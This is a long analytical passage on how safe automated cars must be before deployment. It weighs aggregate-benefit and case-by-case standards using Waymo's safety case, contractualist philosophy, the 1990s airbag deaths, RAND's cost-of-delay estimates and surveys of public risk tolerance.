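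Each entry in Waymo's safety case has columns for its limitations and the alternatives its authors rejected, partly to counter the tendency to collect only favourable evidence. The authors are independent of the engineers who developed the tests, but they and their reviewers all work for Waymo.

### How claims about hazards limit the average

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before each release. For one criterion, Waymo compares the predicted collision rate with a human benchmark and checks whether the new version is worse than earlier ones. Others concern traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries. Favarò and colleagues call choosing between aggregate statistics and standards for single events a "false choice", because a company needs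 both.

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests combine case-by-case comparison with aggregate scoring. In each scenario, the software does better than, worse than or as well as NIEON, a model of an attentive driver. Waymo adds up the results within each group of similar scenarios, and each group has its own minimum score. Suppose a group contains 100 equally weighted encounters with pedestrians, and the software does better in 12 and worse in 5. Its net score is 7, so it passes if the minimum is 7 or lower, despite the 5 negative flips. Good results in encounters with other cars can't make up for a low score with pedestrians, because each type of situation is tested separately.

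The final decision is less strict. A safety board considers all twelve criteria together, none automatically outranks the others, and one failing indicator rarely decides the outcome. But a single event can block a release, and Favarò and colleagues report that this has happened.

Waymo does not publish its targets, so outsiders can't tell how much bad performance it tolerates in any group. Its criterion for traffic rules includes minimum test scores and targets for success on the road, so an 82% reduction in injury crashes would not by itself be enough to pass. Yet Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The tests may have missed the problem, or the targets may have allowed it. A regulator could tell which if it saw the targets and test results.

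### Leaving out the situations where the system does worse

A developer can also meet a claim about a particular hazard by restricting the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. For example, the developer can keep the system out of fog instead of improving how it drives in fog. The figures in the following hypothetical example are crashes per million miles.

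| Weather | Share of miles | People | Automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 5 | 2 |
| Fog | 5% | 8 | 12 |
| All | 100% | 5.15 | 2.5 |

The system more than halves crashes overall but makes driving in fog more dangerous. If it drives only in clear weather and people drive in fog, the overall crash rate falls further, to 2.3, and driving becomes no more dangerous in either kind of weather. The restriction therefore helps under both the aggregate-benefit standard and the stricter standard, which considers each type of situation separately.

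A restriction works only for weaknesses that the developer knows about and conditions that the car can recognise. Even in clear weather, a system restricted to it may still cause crashes that people would have avoided. Conditions can also change during a journey. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a system for traffic jams that must hand control back to the driver under certain conditions. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the car stops in its lane, so the restriction creates a hazard that human driving does not have. When BMW engineers simulated an example motorway system, crashes fell by about 32% overall but became more frequent in manoeuvres of this kind.

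Besides adjusting the weather conditions its cars may drive in, Waymo introduces new software gradually, caps the number of miles the fleet may drive and decides how many of those miles each city gets. The cap limits how many people are hurt if the risk per mile is higher than predicted, though it doesn't lower that risk. Regulators can also make the operating domain, meaning where and in what conditions the cars may drive, a formal limit. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo attached a statement and map of the domain that the state's motor vehicle department had approved on 21 November 2025.

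### What a net figure can hide

Koopman and Widen make the main criticism of average-based safety cases in a paper in the *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*. They accept a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They worry about negligent driving, recurring defects and the transfer of risk to vulnerable people.

In one of Koopman and Widen's hypotheticals, automated cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death occurs because a car rolled through a stop sign. There is a net benefit overall and for pedestrians as a group. The manufacturer could probably prevent the remaining deaths by making the cars stop, but it would not need to do so if its safety argument relied only on the net figure. A human driver who ran a stop sign and killed someone could not use years of safe driving as a defence, and Koopman and Widen want the same rule for computer drivers.

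Koopman and Widen also warn against leaving out crashes that are someone else's fault, such as when a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* leaves out collisions that other people cause through misconduct and the system cannot prevent. This is reasonable if the crashes really were unavoidable, but it gives the developer an incentive to classify crashes as unavoidable. Koopman and Widen propose requiring both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer total crashes than human drivers have.

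Every car in a fleet also runs the same software, so one faulty update or a city-wide power cut can affect hundreds of robotaxis at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently. Past averages may therefore be a poor guide to the next month. A safety case needs a separate claim about such failures, for example that the company can detect a bad update and withdraw it quickly.

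Koopman and Widen therefore want developers to show that the risk from each kind of behaviour is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) or not unreasonable, as well as showing a positive risk balance. Their examples are mostly invented, and they concede that some are too specific to be likely. But the school bus violations are a real case of a recurring fault in a system with a good overall record. A 2024 follow-up, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers whether the definitions of risk and safety need to change.

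### Where should the demands stop?

A defender of the aggregate standard can reply that demands about single hazards have no natural stopping point. Engineers can always divide a hazard further, from "pedestrians" to "pedestrians at night" to "pedestrians at night in dark coats", and eventually find one that the system handles worse than people do. Meeting each demand may also delay the benefit. Suppose a fleet would prevent 180 injuries a year and cause 80, and engineers need a year to remove a fault that causes 5 of the 80. Waiting for the repair would mean 100 more injuries that year, and the repair would take 20 years to prevent as many.

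European lawmakers faced a similar problem when they negotiated the AI Act. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) contrasts the European Commission's proposal, which would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with the more flexible wording that the Parliament and Council wanted. Taken literally, "as far as possible" would require developers to keep reducing risks until they abandoned the product. A test of reasonableness would let them stop once the effort of reducing a risk further was obviously disproportionate to the risk.

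ALARP and absence of unreasonable risk already include such a limit, so the reply is strongest against a demand that a system be no worse than people at any task. It is weaker against Koopman and Widen, who object to recurring harm that a company could prevent at reasonable cost. In the example, the company could also keep its cars away from situations where the fault occurs, or release the fleet and repair the fault within the year. Either way, it would still prevent all or nearly all of the 100 injuries.

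The limit brings costs and benefits back into the argument. An engineer who decides that a repair is too expensive is weighing some people's injuries against other people's money or time, much as the aggregate-benefit standard does. But the company still has to defend each remaining hazard separately, and it can't use a good record elsewhere to excuse failing to make a cheap repair.

### Putting ethics into the case

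When several designs are equally safe overall, engineers may choose between them without recording why. Menon and Alexander want the safety case to include this choice. They describe ten "risk profiles", each of which prioritizes reducing one kind of risk, such as the most frequent accidents, the most severe ones or those that harm a particular group.

Two of the profiles concern fairness. Suppose cyclists face a risk of 30 and car occupants a risk of 20 over the same distance, and a developer can remove 20 units of risk in total. "Fairness in improvement" cuts each group's risk by 10, which leaves cyclists at 20 and occupants at 10. "Fairness in outcome" reduces the highest risk first and brings both groups to 15. The total is 30 either way, so the two are equal under a positive risk balance.

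Menon and Alexander provide a template for the argument. The developer states the ethical requirements, translates them into design requirements, gives evidence that the car meets them, and watches for new behaviour that conflicts with them. For instance, an ethical requirement to protect children might become a design requirement for sensors that distinguish children from adults, with test results as evidence.

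The template leaves the choice of profile to the developer. A company could openly favour its passengers over pedestrians, but it would have to argue that this was compatible with the law and with what the public could reasonably expect. The main benefit is that pedestrians could find out about the choice and object.

BMW engineers have borrowed a different structure, PrOACT-URL, from the assessment of medicines in Europe. The manufacturer defines the problem and the objectives, compares having the system with not having it, and sets out the consequences, trade-offs and uncertainties. The regulator then decides how much risk to tolerate and checks whether the decision is consistent with others. The comparison is apt because both industries must seek approval with limited data and then watch for rare harms. Favourable and unfavourable effects appear side by side, so a new kind of crash remains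 visible even if the overall balance is positive. The structure sets no limit on the size of an unfavourable effect.

Researchers at the University of York have extended the safety case into an ethics assurance argument, in which the top claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, not only that it is safe. The supporting claims cover benefits, harms, people's control over their own lives, and whether all these are distributed fairly. A developer who uses the argument has to consider whether the people who bear the risk also benefit. Pedestrians in a city with robotaxis bear some of the risk even if they never ride in one. They share in the benefit if the cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but if the cars hit more, the company can't complete the argument by pointing to the safety of its passengers.

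## Is it fair that some people are harmed so that fewer are harmed overall?

Deploying an AI system that harms some people can be fair if it lowers everyone's risk and nobody could have known who would be harmed. Deployment is much harder to defend if the system makes a recognisable group, such as children, less safe. But if the system is rejected, existing practice will go on harming people whom the system would have spared. A rule that no group may be worse off answers much, but not all, of the objection to each standard.

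### Why one person's gain does not make up for another's loss

The main objection to adding up harms is that people are separate. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person bears the pain and enjoys the health. But if a robotaxi fleet spares 180 people and injures 80 others, nobody experiences the net gain of 100. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's similar point that if two people each have a toothache, nobody suffers twice the pain. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons, after John Rawls.

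Contractualism holds that an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People may reject a principle only because of what it would do to someone in their position. A lower total of well-being is not a reason for rejection, since no individual suffers it. Scanlon developed the theory, and his *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) grounds it in the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to other people.

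Suppose we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of other people a mild headache. If we add up the harms, enough headaches will outweigh Ann's death. A contractualist compares the claims one at a time and would save Ann, because her claim is stronger than any other person's.

Scanlon still lets the greater number break the tie when the strongest claims on each side are equally serious. If the 80 injuries that the fleet causes are as severe as the 180 it prevents, the individual claims are equally strong, and the greater number of prevented injuries is a reason to deploy the fleet. The objection is strongest when a company accepts a few deaths in exchange for many small benefits, such as shorter journeys. Philosophers still dispute the tie-breaking argument, and *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) quotes Scanlon as saying that he was "under no illusion"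 that he had solved the problem.

Scanlon judges general principles instead of single actions, partly because small effects add up within one life. A pedestrian crosses the road tens of thousands of times, so the risk that matters to her is her lifetime risk from the way a fleet drives. People also have reason to want assurance that others will not treat them in certain ways, which Scanlon, following John Stuart Mill, calls security. On this view, a pedestrian could object to cars that roll through stop signs even if her overall risk had fallen, because she could no longer rely on them to stop.

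### The reply that everyone's risk falls

Defenders of aggregate benefit can answer that people should judge a system by the risks they face beforehand. If a system lowers everyone's risk, it is in the interest of everyone, including the people it will eventually harm. The philosopher Johann Frick made the fullest contractualist case for this reply in 2015. In his main example, as Rüger presents it, a virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

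| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| Damages a leg | Every child survives with one leg paralysed |
| Fails at random | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
| Fails for known children | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 children with a known gene die |

Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The vaccine that fails at random then has an expected value of 9.99, so a guardian who cared only about one child would choose it over the leg-damaging vaccine. The same reasoning applies to every child. About 1,000 children will die, but we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child, given what anyone knew at the time.

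We can't say this to the families of the 1,000 children with the known gene. Frick therefore prefers the leg-damaging vaccine to the one that fails for these children, even though the two vaccines that fail for some children lead to about the same number of deaths.

The rival, ex post version of contractualism compares what will in fact happen to people. With a million children, the vaccine that fails at random is practically certain to let at least one die, and death is worse than a paralysed leg. This version would therefore require leaving a million children with a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally defended ex post reasoning but, as Rüger notes, has since changed his position and credited Frick's work. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who gave the example of the two boys, still reject the ex ante argument.

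Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving made a similar argument. It noted that compulsory vaccination harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone has an interest in a lower risk of infection. The Commission used this comparison to defend programming cars to keep the number of victims low, provided that this reduces the risk to every road user equally. It did not offer the comparison as a general argument for licensing automated cars.

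The comparison between robotaxis and vaccines works well for sensor failures that could affect anyone, but less well when a person's risk depends on who they are. Doctors don't give a vaccine to someone with a known severe allergy to it, but a pedestrian whom a car's sensors detect poorly can't opt out of meeting robotaxis.

### When some people's risk rises

The reply fails if anyone's risk goes up. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to poorer pedestrians. Total deaths would fall, but deploying the robotaxis would not be in the pedestrians' interest.

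Frick breaks a policy down into a million identical gambles, one for each child. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* deals with everyday activities that don't divide up this way, because different people face different risks. In driving, for example, a child, a cyclist and a passenger usually have different chances of being in a crash and of surviving it.

A harder problem arises when the people at risk could in principle be identified, but nobody has identified them. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one with weak glass and 25 with strong glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box or the strong ones. If he shoots at the weak box, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the strong boxes, the glass cracks and permanently disfigures all 25 people inside, which lowers the value of each life from 10 to 9.5.

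If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist will save her, because her claim is far stronger than anyone else's. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box, so the expected value for each is 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under the ex ante view, you should then let one person die to spare 25 people a much smaller harm. Rüger finds it implausible that making the glass opaque should matter so much, and thinks the ex ante view allows the adding-up that contractualism was supposed to avoid.

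A developer that has never measured how well its automated car detects wheelchair users can similarly say that, as far as anyone knows, the car lowers everyone's risk. Frick accepts this kind of ignorance only if finding out more would require spending more than we can justifiably be expected to. A developer that could cheaply run the test therefore can't use its ignorance as a defence. This removes the incentive to avoid testing, but it doesn't solve Rüger's puzzle, since some information will always be too expensive or impossible to get.

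Even when everyone's risk falls, the people who are harmed may still have a claim afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the risk was justified to them in advance, the theory gives them no further claim when they are hurt. This is a good reason not to judge a deployment only by its risks beforehand, since a company can be right to deploy a system and still owe something to the people it injures.

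### Airbags in the 1990s

Airbags in American cars have saved many people and killed a few others. By late 1997, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that airbags had saved about 2,600 lives. It had also confirmed that they had caused nearly 90 deaths in low-speed crashes that the victims would probably have survived without an airbag. Airbags had therefore saved about 30 people for each person they killed, and easily met the aggregate-benefit standard.

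The benefits and harms of airbags went to different people. Most of those saved were drivers, while more than half of those killed were children, including babies in rear-facing seats close to the dashboard. Some of the others killed were short women who sat near the steering wheel. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated in 1997 that, in frontal crashes, passenger airbags reduced deaths among front-seat passengers by nearly a fifth overall but raised the risk of death for those under ten by about a third.

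So the argument that everyone's risk falls worked for most adults but failed for children in the front seat. Most of the airbags that harmed these children inflated as their makers intended, unlike the improperly inflating airbags that the German Commission discussed. Airbags had to inflate very forcefully because federal tests required them to protect an unbelted man of average size in a 30 mph crash.

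NHTSA kept airbags compulsory and changed the conditions that made them dangerous to particular people.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1996 | NHTSA required more prominent warnings, including advice to put children in the back seat |
| 1997 | It let carmakers install less forceful airbags |
| 1998 | It let owners in certain risk groups have an on-off switch fitted |
| 2000 | It required advanced airbags, phased in over several years, that pass tests with dummies representing infants, small children and small women |

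The weaker airbags could give less protection to large adults who did not wear seat belts, and NHTSA accepted some of that risk to protect children. Deaths caused by airbags became much rarer in newer cars, while airbags continued to save lives.

Strict case-by-case dominance would have kept airbags out of cars, while a regulator that looked only at aggregate benefit would have had no reason to change them. Testing each group separately could have revealed the danger to children before the first child died, and fixing it did not require giving up driver airbags, which saved most of the lives.

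### The people whom existing practice fails

Case-by-case dominance raises a fairness problem too. In the worked example, rejecting the AI under this standard protects the 80 people whom only the AI would fail, but leaves 180 others with errors that the AI would have avoided. The 80 have no better claim to protection than the 180, because they differ only in that existing practice happens to serve them well.

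Scanlon observes that when a moral principle requires a sacrifice, we tend to ask whether it demands too much of people who are already well placed. He argues that we should also ask whether the people who would gain have sufficient reason to accept what will happen to them if no one makes the sacrifice.

Scanlon criticises the political philosopher Gerald Gaus on similar grounds. For Gaus, a moral rule must give every citizen sufficient reason to prefer it to having no rule. Scanlon objects that one person who doesn't care about people in need could then block any requirement to help them. Case-by-case dominance gives a similar veto to anyone who does well under the current system, even if that person's loss would be small and the gains to others large.

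The victims of delay are hard to take seriously because nobody can name them. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die unless we rescue him. The same money could instead make the mine safer, cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners and saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since his claim to be saved from certain death is stronger than any other miner's claim to a risk reduction of two percentage points.

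But the same reasoning would favour rescuing Jones however many miners there were. With 1,000 miners, rescuing him would lead to 20 expected deaths, and Frick concedes that the ex ante view "goes too far". He would then add a separate principle to account for the greater loss of life. Rüger thinks this addition is ad hoc, and that defenders of the ex post view could just as easily make it.

This reasoning could rule out a system that saves thousands of lives on the roads. About 40,000 Americans die in road accidents each year, or roughly 1 in 8,500 people. A system that cut nearly everyone's risk by 10% would save about 4,000 lives a year, but lower each person's annual risk by only about 1 in 85,000. Suppose it also raised the annual risk for 1,000 particular people by 1 in 10,000. That would cause one extra death among them every ten years, on average. But each of them would have a stronger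 claim against the system than anyone who gained would have for it, because their risk would rise by more than anyone else's fell. A theory that rejected the system for that reason would be very hard to accept.

John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds the same tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He concludes that the ex ante view raises important considerations but may not be a complete ethics of risk. Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people instead of preventing certain harm to a few. That seems right for road safety, where people die whether we deploy or delay.

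### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research organisation RAND estimated how many deaths could result from delaying automated cars. They compared allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures they examined.

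| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

With an early introduction, the cars become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting until 2040 costs 520,000 lives.

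Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model's user supplies the main assumptions, including how fast automated cars spread and improve, how much safer ordinary cars become, and whether automation makes people travel more. The model calculates the resulting deaths but doesn't predict which assumptions will prove correct.

The full report, *The Enemy of Good*, found that waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term under any of the conditions examined. The number of deaths was similar in some conditions and more than half a million higher in the worst case. Over shorter periods, early introduction saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to the report as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

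Cars that are only 10% safer add very little to these totals directly. If they drove 2% of all miles, national deaths would fall by 0.2%, or about 80 a year. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of all miles would cut deaths by 72%, or nearly 29,000 a year. The case for starting early therefore depends on whether it speeds up improvement and adoption. RAND assumed that cars would improve faster if they drove more miles in more varied conditions.

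If cars learn from their mistakes on public roads, early passengers and pedestrians bear risks from which later ones benefit, and a total of lives saved doesn't show whether that is fair. Koopman objects more broadly that such a total leaves out who dies and whether the company could have prevented it. Kalra herself thought that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than caution would, so the right time to deploy the cars was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a robotics company, and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and stated that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

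Some companies made much larger claims. Issues in Science and Technology's *Selling AI* (2019) criticises carmakers and Waymo's then chief executive, John Krafcik, for suggesting that automated vehicles could save 1.25 million lives a year worldwide. The figure depends on roads, driving conditions and drivers everywhere being like those in the few countries where companies were developing the cars. RAND's estimates cover only the United States, and their totals over 50 years are smaller than this figure for a single year.

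Some of RAND's premises no longer held by 2026. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and the technology has spread mainly through company-run robotaxi fleets. More importantly, *The Enemy of Good* said that waiting might cause few or no extra deaths if cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but described that condition as implausible. Waymo came close to meeting it, with about 80% fewer injury crashes than average drivers over 271 million miles, which is less than a hundredth of 1% of the distance Americans drive in a year.

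At least one company has shown that cars can become much safer than average while the fleet is still small. This weakens the case for selling cars that are barely better than average and strengthens the case against holding back cars that are already much safer. Each mile driven by a car that is 80% safer prevents eight times as much harm as one driven by a car that is 10% safer. The evidence is still limited to one company, certain cities and mainly non-fatal crashes.

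RAND was also partly right about learning on the road. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after 13 incidents in which vehicles entered closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo had missed or tolerated the fault in testing, but its fleet was small enough for it to act before anyone was hurt.

### Stopping a medical trial early

During a medical trial, an independent committee examines the results at planned points to judge whether it is still fair to make the control group wait for the treatment. If the benefit is already clear, the committee can recommend stopping the trial so that those patients can have the treatment too.

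The committee needs stronger evidence to stop a trial early than it would at the end, because each extra look at the data raises the odds of seeing an impressive result by chance. In one common design with a single look halfway through, the difference must be large enough that chance alone would produce it in about one in 200 trials, instead of the usual one in 20. Trials that stop early also tend to overstate the benefit, since a committee is most likely to stop a trial when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

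On this comparison, Waymo's record on injuries is strong enough to justify offering the service more widely in similar conditions, but its record on deaths is not yet that clear. A regulator could also let a fleet expand but keep it away from schools until the company had fixed a fault in how its cars behave around school buses, just as a committee could recommend a treatment for most patients while continuing to study a group with worse results.

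The comparison with drug trials is limited because patients agree to take part, whereas pedestrians don't agree to share the road with robotaxis. Driving software also changes during testing, while a drug stays the same. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a critic who points out that a drug company can't escape the rules on trials by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds this argument and the case for saving lives equally compelling. The two are compatible if the company follows the rules while it gathers evidence and an independent body decides when the evidence is good enough.

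### How ordinary manoeuvres distribute risk

A car distributes risk even when no crash is imminent, for example through how much room it gives a cyclist. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) draws on the idea of a "statistical trolley" from *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019). In the traditional trolley problem, someone must choose who dies in a single emergency, whereas in the statistical version, cars meet the same ordinary situation millions of times. Some crashes are then inevitable, and the distances the cars keep affect who is in them.

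Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany to position an automated car between two other vehicles. The middle position made a crash least likely, and any crash would kill everyone involved. The 1,807 participants who showed they understood the task tended to move the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it. They accepted a higher chance of a crash to lower the chance of the one that would kill the most people. They chose similarly when they imagined themselves inside the automated car, which suggests that passengers may accept some extra risk for the sake of others, though the survey put them in no actual danger.

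Following these preferences would put more risk on people who travel alone. The difference might even out for drivers who sometimes travel alone and sometimes with their families, but not for cyclists, who are nearly always alone. Participants partly offset this by giving a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but when the vehicle on the other side also held one person, the difference could have been due to chance.

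Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios with software that minimised the automated car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. These risks can differ because the same crash may be much worse for a cyclist than for the people in the car, and a driver may not have noticed a car in the blind spot.

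The car that minimised average risk accepted about 7% to 9% more risk than a car that considered only itself, while the risk to each other road user fell by 8% to 22%. Considering only other people was the worst policy overall, because the car took on so much risk itself. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the automated car, and the researchers chose how uncertain other drivers were about its movements, so the percentages may not hold on real roads. Still, the study shows that an engineer can shift risk between groups before any emergency occurs.

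### Does a rule for each group answer both objections?

Koopman proposes several separate requirements for a system, including less harm overall and no substantive increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. Suppose human driving exposes car occupants and everyone else to a risk of 100 each. One automated car lowers this to 50 for its occupants and 60 for others, while a second, designed to give more weight to other people's safety, lowers it to 54 and 50. The second car's occupants face 4 more units of risk than the first car's, but they are still far safer than with a human driver. Neither car increases risk for either group, so both meet the second requirement here, and the second car reduces total harm more if the groups are the same size.

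Such a rule answers most of the objection to aggregate benefit, because a company can't make one group less safe to make another safer. It also answers most of the objection to case-by-case dominance, because a few unpredictable failures don't keep a much safer system off the road. But it works only if the groups are drawn narrowly enough. A rule that protected "front-seat passengers" as a single group would have allowed the airbags that killed children, because those airbags made front-seat passengers safer overall.

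A strict version could also let a tiny increase in one small group's risk block thousands of rescues, as in the example of the 1,000 people. The history of airbags suggests a more flexible approach. A regulator could treat any rise in a group's risk as a fault that the company must fix or avoid, and allow deployment in the meantime only if the extra risk is small and waiting would lead to many more deaths.

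## Why does a single failure weigh so heavily with the public and the courts?

People tend to judge an automated system by failures they can picture, especially those they think a person would have avoided. In experiments, they abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes smaller ones than they do. They also say driverless cars must be several times safer than human drivers. A system can therefore meet the aggregate-benefit standard and still lose public trust. But promising case-by-case dominance is risky too, because the promise is broken the first time the system does worse than what it replaced. Courts focus on single failures because a lawsuit usually begins with one injured person.

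About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. One was a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car near Phoenix, and none of the other deaths got nearly as much attention, according to *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021). The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after the crash. The timing is consistent with the crash having caused the rise, but two polls can't prove it.

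### Losing confidence after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with about 2,400 people to find out why people reject algorithms that predict better than they do. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Before the main task, some made 15 practice predictions and then saw the right answers. Others saw a statistical model's predictions with the right answers, a third group did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

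The model was more accurate in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task, and nearly twice as large when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across the studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and the model did better for 83% of them. Even that 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform.

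In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people with no practice and 2.5 among those who had seen its results. People who saw that their own errors were larger than the model's showed no statistically significant change in confidence in themselves. People also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in their own judgement can't fully explain their choice.

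These results count against the expectation that a good average will win people over, because many participants still chose the worse option after seeing the evidence case by case. However, only a few dollars were at stake. Participants also saw all of the model's errors, including those on students whom people also judged badly, so the studies measure the reaction to errors in general, not to negative flips in particular.

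People seem more willing to accept an imperfect algorithm when they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use one if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A radiologist who can overrule an AI has such control, but a robotaxi passenger has very little.

*Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), from Britain's Department for Transport, reports on six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle in Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. When participants considered examples of road incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. On that assumption, almost any crash looks like a negative flip, a failure that a person would have avoided, even if it followed a sudden cut-in that the UN's simulated drivers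 could not have avoided.

### Harm from something meant to protect

People react especially badly when a safety device causes the harm it should prevent, a reaction psychologists call betrayal aversion. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes an experiment in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars with different airbags. In a serious accident, the occupant's risk of death was 2% in the first car and 1% in the second, but the second car's airbag added a 0.01% risk of killing someone who would otherwise have survived.

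In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 people would die in the first car and 101 in the second, one of them killed by the airbag. Most people avoided the safer airbag, according to ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*. Under the scoring rule of Richens, Beard and Thompson, choosing the first car requires a harm aversion (λ) above 99, if the airbag death is the only harm the second car adds. But Newsday reports that most people chose the safer car when the researchers attributed the extra risk to other factors that might make the airbag inflate harder. People were evidently reacting to the cause of the death as well as its probability.

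Koehler and Gershoff (2005) defend this reaction in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. One argument for it is that people cannot check the protectors they rely on, so they have reason to treat a protector's failures as especially serious. People judge treason by a military officer to be a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor. The argument is a good reason to punish a negligent manufacturer severely, but a weaker reason to choose a car in which twice as many people die.

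Aversion to betrayal also varies. In *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011), people were more willing to pick the safer product when the betrayal was an omission instead of an action, or when they were choosing for someone else. Regulators always choose for other people, so they may find it easier than car buyers to accept a small risk of betrayal. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a survey of 888 Americans in which just over a third were betrayal averse. The possibility of betrayal lowered vaccine acceptance by 8% to 26%, and lowered it most when the risk came from scientists or the government.

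### How safe do people say driverless cars must be?

The table gives the main survey results. It draws on two sources not cited earlier, *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* by Liu, Wang and Vincent, and *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* by Suraci, which reports surveys by the British consultancy DG Cities.

| Survey | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shariff and colleagues, first study | 1,745 Americans | 11% would ride in a driverless car 10% safer than the average driver |
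| Shariff and colleagues, third study | 1,925 online participants | On average, they wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,048 people in South Korea and China | They wanted the risk of death to be about a fifth of what they would accept from human-driven cars |
| Suraci, December 2024 | 1,000 people in the UK | 37% would use a car as safe as a careful and competent driver, 57% one that was slightly safer, and about 75% one that was much safer |

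One reason for these demands is that most people think they drive better than average. Half of the Americans in the first study believed that at least 66% of accidents would not happen if everyone drove as they did. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, concludes that a self-driving car that is safer than the average driver may not be safe enough for most drivers.

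When Shariff and colleagues told participants about this bias, participants lowered their estimate of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands of driverless cars didn't change significantly. Lack of trust may matter more. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each exactly as safe as the average driver. The students were less willing to accept the risks of the self-driving car, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did.

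Many people also underestimate the harm that human drivers do. When DG Cities asked its respondents how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, the average guess was 11,402. The official figure was 29,711. People who think the roads are safer than they are will see less benefit in a car that reduces injuries.

These surveys are a poor basis for setting a legal standard. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in their first study misread the scale as a ranking of drivers, so the figure of 11% is only approximate. In the South Korean survey, half of respondents would accept human-driven cars only if the risk of death were about an eighth of its actual level. In a 2019 Chinese survey by Liu, Yang and Xu, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, the risk would have to be about a ninetieth of its actual level. Taken literally, these answers would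 rule out ordinary cars, which people in both countries use every day.

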